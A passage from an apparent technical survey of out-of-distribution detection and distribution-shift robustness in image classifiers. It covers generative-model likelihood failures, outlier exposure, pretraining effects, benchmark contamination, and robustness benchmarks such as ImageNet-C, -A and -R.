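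Both designs require someone to supply outliers in advance. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) call this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary produces them. They also give a reason not to rely on the classifier to detect outliers. Suppose a classifier can solve its task perfectly by using only the first pixel of each image. Its features then record nothing else, and it will be confident about any image with a familiar first pixel. A model that estimates the probability of the whole image avoids this problem, at least in principle.

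### Models that estimate how probable an input is

The idea of refusing inputs that a probability model finds unlikely goes back at least to 1994. By 2018, neural networks could estimate probability densities for whole photographs. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predictions together. Glow uses a chain of reversible steps f to turn an image x into a vector of the same size, and trains f so that these vectors look like samples from a Gaussian distribution p_z. The density of the image is then

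log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Both models learn by making the training images as probable as possible, so an unfamiliar image ought to get a lower likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this and found the opposite. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model assigns a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on clothing averaged 2.96 on clothing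 and 1.83 on handwritten digits.

PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, two other types of generative model, had the same problem. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave higher likelihood to house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood, as expected. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all. Choi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 failure independently, and Hendrycks and colleagues found it in an improved PixelCNN, whose AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing.

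### Why the likelihood misleads

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected Glow's stretching term, which was larger for house numbers. They retrained the model with that term held constant for every image, but house numbers still scored higher. They explain that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so the dataset "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

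One dimension is enough to show the effect. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, log p(x) is a constant minus x²/2. Data with variance 1, like the data the model learned from, average 0.5 below that constant. Data with the same mean and variance 0.5 average only 0.25 below it, so the model rates them as more probable. For images, Nalisnick and colleagues expanded log p around the shared mean x₀:

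E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr(∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*))

Here p* is the training data, q is the other dataset, and the Σ matrices record how much each varies. Near a peak the density curves downwards, so ∇² log p is negative. If q varies less than p*, the difference of the Σ matrices is negative too, and the product is positive. For the constant-stretch version of Glow, they showed that the product is positive for house numbers whatever weights the network learns. They admit that the approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that fading images towards grey, which reduces their variation, would raise their likelihood.

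A related explanation is that the most probable point of a distribution can be a very unusual sample. Choi and colleagues take a Gaussian with 784 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the centre, but a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 784 squared values that each average 1, so it is nearly always close to 784, give or take about 40. Almost every sample therefore lies in a thin shell about 28 from the centre. The density at the centre is e³⁹² times as high as on the shell, but the region around the centre is so small that samples practically never land there. Similarly, if a biased coin comes up heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but that sequence would practically never occur.

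In information theory, the typical set is the region where a model's samples almost always land. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers fall outside this set, in a region of high density that the model almost never samples from. This would explain why images generated by the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

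### Repairs

Choi and colleagues trained five generative models and scored each input by the average of its log-likelihoods minus their variance, which lowers the score of inputs on which the models disagree. This correctly flagged house numbers as outliers. The success puzzled them because, in their Gaussian example, this score is also highest at the centre. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2019, and Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of only 22% with the method when they trained on clothing and tested on digits.

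Ren and colleagues had a different diagnosis. They found that the likelihood of a clothing picture depended heavily on how much of it was empty black background, with a correlation of 0.85. Digits have a lot of black background, so they score well. They treat an input as a background part and a meaningful part, and try to cancel the background by comparing two models:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

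The first model, θ, is trained on the normal data. The second, θ₀, has the same design but is trained on copies of that data with a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, replaced. This destroys shapes such as sleeves and collars but leaves the overall statistics, so both models should score the background about equally, and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. An input with a low ratio is treated as an outlier.

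| Normal data | Outliers | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The DNA test is the most realistic of the three. An estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from bacteria that nobody has yet identified, so a bacterial classifier regularly meets unknown classes. Likelihood failed there for a similar reason, since it depended strongly on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence. The ratio still beat every other method Ren and colleagues tried. The Mahalanobis distance scored 94.2% on clothing against digits but only 52.5% on DNA, which is close to guessing. Ren and colleagues did use outliers to choose how much damage to apply, though different ones from those in the test.

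An AUROC of 9% means that likelihood separates the two datasets very well, only in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would fix that pair and break others, such as a house-number model that meets CIFAR-10. The 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs it computes

ε̂ = | −(1/M) · (log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_M)) − H |

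where H is the average of −log p over the training data. The batch counts as an outlier if ε̂ is larger than for 99% of batches drawn from held-out normal data.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this method caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging 1% of normal batches. It caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images matched those of the faces so closely that no threshold could separate them. Needing batches is a serious limit because a deployed system often gets one input at a time from each user, which is the situation Choi and colleagues considered.

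Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to the same problem. They continued training their improved PixelCNN on pairs of images, one normal and one outlier, with a penalty whenever the outlier's negative log-likelihood did not exceed the normal image's by at least the number of pixels. AUROC against house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, and the average over eight outlier sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. A CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure did better still, reaching 98.4% on house numbers. The method also worked on small language models trained on a standard collection of English text. Using Wikipedia text as the outliers raised the AUROC of a word-level model from 81.2% to 99.2% on web text such as emails and product reviews.

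### How many outliers, and which ones

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tested how few outliers a detector needs in training. They used a standard anomaly detection test, in which one class of images is normal and the remaining classes are anomalies. On the ImageNet version, a plain two-way classifier trained on the normal class and 256 random images beat the best earlier methods. A single well-chosen outlier image gave an AUROC of 79.3%, but there is no obvious way to choose it without knowing what the anomalies look like. Fort and colleagues likewise found that pretrained vision models need only a few known outliers.

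With fewer than 32 outliers, Liznerski and colleagues got better results from a network that pulls normal images towards a fixed point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. Both approaches needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes. Random photographs helped little in finding unusual textures or defects in manufactured parts, where an anomaly can be as small as a scratch.

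*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested the method on a larger scale. On CIFAR-10, exposure to 300,000 random images raised the MSP's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%, leaving little room for improvement. The larger tests used ImageNet and datasets of bird, car and aircraft types. The table gives average AUROC, using the largest logit as the score.

| Training | New classes | Familiar classes, changed appearance |
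|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Exposure to scene photographs | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Exposure to photographs from YFCC15M, a large general collection | 71.1% | 73.1% |

Exposure made the average worse in every case, although scene photographs improved the detection of new ImageNet classes from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier half. For birds, they lowered detection from 88.3% to 79.2%. Exposure also lowered a combined measure of detection and correct classification.

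The study attributes the difference to how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. The nearest neighbours of the test outliers were usually training outliers in the CIFAR experiments but often were not in the larger ones, where detection got worse as the distance between the two sets grew. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that the two need not be close, which they based on easy cases such as emojis shown to a house-number classifier.

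Some of the harder cases from Hendrycks and colleagues fit the later explanation better. Their Tiny ImageNet classifier's score for detecting unfamiliar ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9% after it trained on other ImageNet pictures as outliers. Their scene classifier trained on the same kind of outliers and barely improved at detecting new scenes. The CIFAR-100 classifier is an exception. It got no better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, even though its training outliers came from a web collection that had included those images until the researchers removed them.

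## The view that large-scale pretraining solved the detection benchmarks

Most of the detectors described so far start from a network trained only on the in-distribution data. That training doesn't teach the network what separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, so its features may put the two close together. On the pretraining view, this was the main obstacle. A network first trained on a large and varied dataset learns to distinguish far more kinds of objects than its final classifier has to name, and a simple score from 2016 or 2018 then works well on its features.

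The first signs came before 2021. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported in 2019 that pretraining improves OOD detection in networks other than transformers, the design behind current language models. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older text models, such as averaged word vectors, with transformers such as BERT, which had first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. They trained each model to label film reviews as positive or negative, fed it text from five other datasets, and used the MSP as the score. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, some of the older models flagged nearly every normal review when the outliers were newsgroup posts, which is worse than guessing. The transformers always beat guessing, although their confidence on reviews and on outliers still overlapped.

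The quantity of text can't fully explain this. Some of the older models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that varied pretraining text and training models to predict hidden parts of the data might help, but they left the question open.

### The CIFAR result of 2021

Fort and colleagues made the strongest case, using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, the pair of datasets that had resisted earlier methods. They took a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection with more than 20,000 labelled classes. They continued training all its weights on CIFAR-100, then scored the test images from both datasets with two existing methods, the MSP and the basic Mahalanobis distance, which uses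 only the last features. They repeated the experiment with other pretrained networks, including BiT, which is a ResNet, and MLP-Mixer, which is neither a ResNet nor a transformer.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
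| ViT with a ResNet as its first stage | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The previous best result, 85%, came from a model built for out-of-distribution detection. Plain MSP on a pretrained ViT beat it by seven points. Without pretraining, MSP had scored about 75% on this pair of datasets, and outlier exposure had added almost nothing. So replacing the network helped far more than improving the scoring method or adding outliers had.

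AUROC makes the result look slightly better than it is. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the best network still flagged 18.7% of normal CIFAR-100 images using the Mahalanobis distance, and 37.7% using the MSP. The gain was limited to hard outliers. On images of house numbers, the network's AUROC was 97.8%, slightly below the 99% or so that earlier methods had reached.

To find out how much room was left, Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves. A program displayed 20 pictures at a time, drawn from both datasets, and the player clicked on those that belonged to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to remember. The player's AUROC averaged 95.9% over 3,780 pictures, compared with 98.5% for the network when CIFAR-10 was the normal data. The comparison slightly favours the network, because a click gives only a yes or no while the network ranks every picture. Fort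 and colleagues don't present their score as the best a person could do.

Some of the remaining errors came from faults in the test. The CIFAR-10 images that the network placed closest to CIFAR-100 included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Next came cars and trucks that are hard to tell from CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars at 32 by 32 pixels.

Fort and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the network's features to recognise CIFAR-100's hundred classes and the ten outlier classes from CIFAR-10, using one example image per outlier class. Each test image's score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the CIFAR-100 classes. AUROC rose to 98.7%, and to 99.5% with ten images per outlier class. The example images came from the same classes as the test outliers, so these figures measure how well the network learns ten extra classes from a few examples, and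 don't apply to outliers that nobody anticipated.

CLIP, which classifies an image by how well it matches each name in a list, could detect outliers well when the list included the names of the outlier classes. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it reached an AUROC of 69.5% when given only CIFAR-100's names. Adding CIFAR-10's names and using the probability assigned to the CIFAR-100 names as the score raised this to 94.7%, without any training on either dataset. When the outliers were images of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. Later researchers made detection from class names a separate task.

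### How much of the gain came from pretraining

Network design mattered as well as pretraining. The larger BiT and the best ViT were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k and had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the MSP did eight points better on the ViT.

Zhang and colleagues found that transformers trained only on ImageNet's usual thousand classes (ImageNet-1k), without the extra data, were no better at detection than a ResNet-50, although they classified images about five points more accurately. They suspect this is partly because researchers designed most detection scores around convolutional networks such as ResNets. In the same benchmark they tested DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on a large image collection. With its weights fixed and only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, it beat an ordinary classifier of the same size on every detection test.

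Labels in pretraining also help. Fort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiment with a ViT pretrained without labels. Its Mahalanobis AUROC was 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels, which they stopped early so that the two had similar accuracy. The ViT pretrained without labels still beat the earlier record of 85%, so a good part of the gain doesn't depend on labels.

A simpler explanation would be that pretrained networks are more accurate, and that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the link between accuracy and detection on 56 ResNet-50s, trained only on ImageNet with different recipes. Averaged over 21 detection scores and eight outlier sets, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level it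 declined slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. Across all 56 models the correlation was only 0.04.

Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training recipes that blend images or otherwise restrain the network. These recipes raise accuracy but also compress the features, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The study held the training data fixed, so its results are not direct evidence against larger pretraining, but they make it unlikely that pretraining works only by raising accuracy.

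### ImageNet and its contaminated outliers

CIFAR's small images are a narrow test, and from about 2021 much of the work moved to classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Those classes cover so much that images outside them are hard to collect. ImageNet-O, an early test set, has 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes that are not among the thousand. It includes only images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, a filter meant to make the set difficult.

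Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random pictures from each common outlier set by eye and found that many contained an object from ImageNet's thousand classes.

| Outlier set | Pictures that contain an ImageNet-1k object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
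| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (general photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

These errors penalise good networks in particular. One picture shows a flying fox, a true outlier, in front of some oranges, an ImageNet class. A pretrained ViT confidently recognised the oranges, so the benchmark counted a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted squirrel monkey with low confidence and got credit for a detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures, error rates fell for both scores they compared, more for the Mahalanobis distance than for the MSP. Pretrained networks were therefore better on the old sets than their benchmark results suggested.

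They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) as a replacement, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. The best detector was again a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set so that 95% of ImageNet pictures passed, it let through roughly 30% of NINCO's outliers, while the same design without the extra pretraining let through nearly 60%. Pretrained networks also detected outliers better than other networks of similar accuracy, which agrees with the results from the 56 ResNets.

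A detector that misses 30% of outliers on average hasn't solved the problem, and it does much worse on some classes. The ViT missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the networks on 17 kinds of artificial image, such as plain black frames, that any detector ought to reject. The ViT with the Mahalanobis distance rejected every black, white and grey frame. A pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted all of them with the Mahalanobis distance and none with the MSP. A blocked or broken camera could easily produce such frames.

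OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adopted NINCO as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. The other is SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects in two of every five pictures. These objects probably lower every near-OOD result on the benchmark somewhat, and those of the best networks most. With the MSP, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone has an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD and 85.2% on far-OOD pictures. The best near-OOD result of any method tested on this network was 82.2%, from a combination of stronger training augmentation and a newer score that prunes the features. No method was best on all of OpenOOD's datasets.

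### Whether pretraining had already shown the network the outliers

The "unseen" classes in these tests are unseen only by the final classifier. ImageNet contains many of the everyday animals and vehicles that make up CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues wanted outlier images for training CIFAR classifiers, they started from 800 ordinary ImageNet classes and had to discard 203 as too close to CIFAR's. ImageNet-21k is many times broader. The network that Fort and colleagues used had almost certainly learned to name trucks and horses before they tested whether it could tell trucks and horses from CIFAR-100's classes. Zhang and colleagues forbid this kind of overlap when a method trains on outliers, because it turns detection into ordinary classification, but their exemption for foundation models allows it. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using networks trained only on ImageNet.

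DNA gives a cleaner test because the outlier classes can be kept out of the pretraining data. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled bacterial DNA by having it predict hidden letters, then trained and tested it on the DNA benchmark of Ren and colleagues. The pretraining data included some sequences from outside the known kinds of bacteria, but none from the later-discovered kinds that serve as test outliers. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 64.8% for an older network to 77.5%. Pretraining can therefore improve detection without prior exposure to the outlier classes, but the detector was still weak. Catching 95% of the new bacteria meant flagging 68% of the known ones.

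Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by splitting NINCO's classes according to whether ImageNet-21k covers them. If pretraining helped mainly through prior exposure, it should help less on classes that ImageNet-21k lacks. The table gives the share of outliers let through with the Mahalanobis distance when 95% of normal pictures pass.

| Network | Classes in ImageNet-21k | Classes not in ImageNet-21k |
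|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-1k only | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 26.8% | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k only | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 52.6% | 31.0% |

The ViT gained 34 points on classes it had seen and 25 on classes it had not, but the ConvNeXt gained twice as much on unseen classes as on seen ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no consistent effect of overlap, and they warn that the groups are uneven, with nine classes in one and 55 in the other. The split is also based on class names, so some of these animals and dishes may have appeared unlabelled in the background of other pictures.

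The fur seal results suggest that prior exposure isn't enough either. ImageNet-21k has a fur seal class, and a ViT that classifies images into all of ImageNet-21k's classes labeled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals correctly. The version retrained on ImageNet's thousand classes accepted nearly all of them as sea lions. The network had learned the distinction, but either the later training or the score didn't use it.

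How much the overlap matters depends on what the detector is for. If a plant classifier needs to reject photographs of dogs, it helps that the network has seen dogs. But Amodei and colleagues were also worried about situations that a system's builders did not anticipate, and a high score on trucks and horses is poor evidence that a detector would catch those.

### Different pretraining favours different scores

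Pretraining also changed which of the old scores works best. On the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, the Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 55.4%, barely better than guessing, compared with 76.0% for the MSP. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performed best.

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, examined this pattern in 296 vision transformers. All were trained on ImageNet-1k, some from scratch, some after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and the rest after CLIP pretraining. ImageNet-21k pretraining with the Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on NINCO, letting through fewer than 30% of outliers in the best cases. For the CLIP networks, the same score did no better than the largest logit, even at similar accuracy. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, which compares the angles between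 image and text vectors, arranges the features in a way that doesn't suit distance-based scores.

The learning rate in the later training mattered too. With ImageNet-21k pretraining and a learning rate of 0.01, most of the networks rejected nearly all of the artificial images. At 0.03, all of them let through at least 30%, even though some were among the most accurate networks in the study. Without the later training, the pretrained networks let through about 40% of NINCO's outliers at best and did badly on the artificial images.

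An engineer who picks a pretrained network for its accuracy and adds the score that worked best on a different network may therefore get a poor detector. The claim that old scores work on better features holds only for particular pairs of network and score, and engineers have to test on outliers to find them.

### Saturated benchmarks and harder ones

By 2025 some researchers thought the usual benchmarks were too easy to be informative. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) describes them as saturated and offers three replacements. ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's thousand classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones and splits close relatives between the two halves, so that a Dalmatian is known and a Great Pyrenees is not. Both halves come from the same collection, so a detector cannot succeed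 by picking up on differences in photographic style. ImageNet-FS-X adds versions of the pictures altered in style or quality. Wilds-FS-X uses photographs from wildlife cameras and satellites, again with some classes held back.

They tested nine detectors based on CLIP. The simplest, MCM, is the MSP computed from CLIP's match between a picture and the class names.

| Test | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, best of nine |
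|---|---|---|
| Older far-OOD sets | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| SSB-hard and NINCO | 63.7% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-X | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.8% | 75.1% |
| Wildlife cameras | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Satellite photographs | 52.8% | 56.4% |

Only the first row looks saturated. All nine methods scored between 90% and 95% there, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The second row also consists of existing benchmarks, which were far from solved. Detection on the satellite photographs was close to guessing, but CLIP without extra training identified the type of building or land use correctly only about a fifth of the time, so a detector built on it had little useful information. Despite CLIP's broad pretraining, its detection still got worse when the outliers were closely related to the known classes.

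The newest results use much larger networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an outlier set from mislabeled ImageNet images. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 validation images and could not match 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Human annotators, using reverse image search and a language model, found that 655 of these show something identifiable that belongs to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray".

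Rozumnyi and colleagues paired eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 outlier scores each, setting the threshold so that 95% of normal pictures passed. The best score on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet let through 80.2% of the outliers. The best of all these pairs, DINOv3 with a recent variant of the Mahalanobis distance, let through 64.4%. DINOv3 has seven billion weights and was pretrained on about 1.7 billion pictures, so a thousandfold increase in pictures had lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points. Models like CLIP let through at least 87% when given only ImageNet's class names. No combination the team tried let through less than 51%, even when the method also compared pictures with lists of other names.

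The same generation of networks does much better on the older sets. EVA-02, another large pretrained network, missed the new outliers 3.8 times as often as NINCO's. It therefore missed about 20% or less of NINCO's outliers, compared with roughly 30% for the best detector of 2023. Pretraining is still reducing error on NINCO, much as it did on CIFAR.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme test, though. The people who first checked ImageNet's labels wrongly accepted every picture in it, and more than half show a near relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. ImageNet's training pictures were collected in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so a classifier that accepts a barb as an electric ray may have learned to do so from mislabelled pictures. The 64% measures how well networks separate close relatives under imperfect labels, and it greatly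 overstates how often they would accept an ordinary picture of something unfamiliar.

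## The view that robust models made detection less necessary

Large-scale pretraining also helped with the other goal Amodei and colleagues had set, that models keep answering correctly when their inputs change. Progress on that goal removes part of the reason for detection. Suppose a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night, and a detector sends every night photograph to a person. If the classifier mislabels 50 of every 100 night photographs, the person's checks prevent 50 mistakes. If a more robust classifier mislabels only 5, the same 100 checks prevent only 5 mistakes, and it may be better to switch the detector off.

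The argument applies to covariate shift, where a right answer exists. In a 2020 study, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretrained text models coped well with such shifts. They trained BERT on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 81.4% on other calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so flagging the letters would have achieved little. They also tested models that rate how similar two sentences are. On text from a new source, the performance of an older recurrent network fell by more than 35%, while that of RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on more text than BERT, rose slightly.

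Image classifiers coped less well with change, and most of the evidence about them comes from harder versions of ImageNet.

### Three harder versions of ImageNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation images with software. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. To score a network on one kind of corruption c, they add up its error rates E at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

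CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the corruptions comparable, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds of corruption. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much worse the network gets. Suppose a network has 20% error on clean images and 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% at the five levels, while AlexNet has 40% on clean images and 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The first score is 200/300, or 67%. The relative score is (200 − 100)/(300 − 200), or 100%, because both networks' errors rise by the same amount.

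| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images because it made fewer mistakes on images in general. Damage increased its error rate slightly more than it increased AlexNet's. Only later and larger networks had a smaller increase than AlexNet.

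ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassifies. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the first filter, 1,452 after the second and 80 after the hand selection. The full set has 7,500 pictures, and the team estimates that its graduate students label about 90% of them correctly. Because the first filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how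 often a classifier errs on an ordinary new photograph.

ImageNet-R changes image style. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had originally been told to collect only photographs. A standard classifier is right about 90% of the time or more on ordinary photographs of the classes in either set.

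| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial images | 1.7% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained with randomly altered copies (AugMix) | 3.8% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 11.4% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.1% | 41.3% |

Ten times as much labelled data gave the biggest gain on ImageNet-A and almost none on ImageNet-R. A vision transformer trained with heavy augmentation did better on ImageNet-A, at 28.2%, but was still far below the students.

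### Effective robustness

More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so a higher score on those images may show only that a network is better in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first is more robust because it loses less accuracy.

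To separate the two, they took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method and plotted each model's accuracy on the normal test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. They first converted each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where further gains are harder. The points then fall close to a straight line, and the line gives a prediction β for any normal accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

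ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on normal images)

One of their shifted sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that a team including three of them had collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The line fits almost perfectly there. Their most accurate model, an EfficientNet trained partly on 300 million extra images from Google, scored 88.3% on ImageNet, which converts to 2.02. The line maps this to about 1.37, which converts back to a predicted 79.7% on ImageNetV2. The model actually scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Its accuracy still fell 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicted.

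Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most robustness methods did not improve accuracy on natural shifts beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicted. Only extra training data helped on several of these shifts, and not reliably. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted. Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with doing better than predicted on ImageNetV2.

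Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. On one test with video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial images scored 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line mainly because they were worse at the normal task, which lowered the accuracy the line predicted for them.

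Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the pessimism about robustness methods. On ImageNet-R, their method of training on distorted copies of images, combined with AugMix, cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their tests and confirmed a large gain there, but the same method had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Both groups were right about the shifts they had tested, but in 2020 nobody had a classifier robust enough to make detection look redundant.

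### What CLIP changed

CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. It trains on batches of captioned pictures with a contrastive loss, which adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a short phrase for each class, and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP never trains on the labelled dataset.

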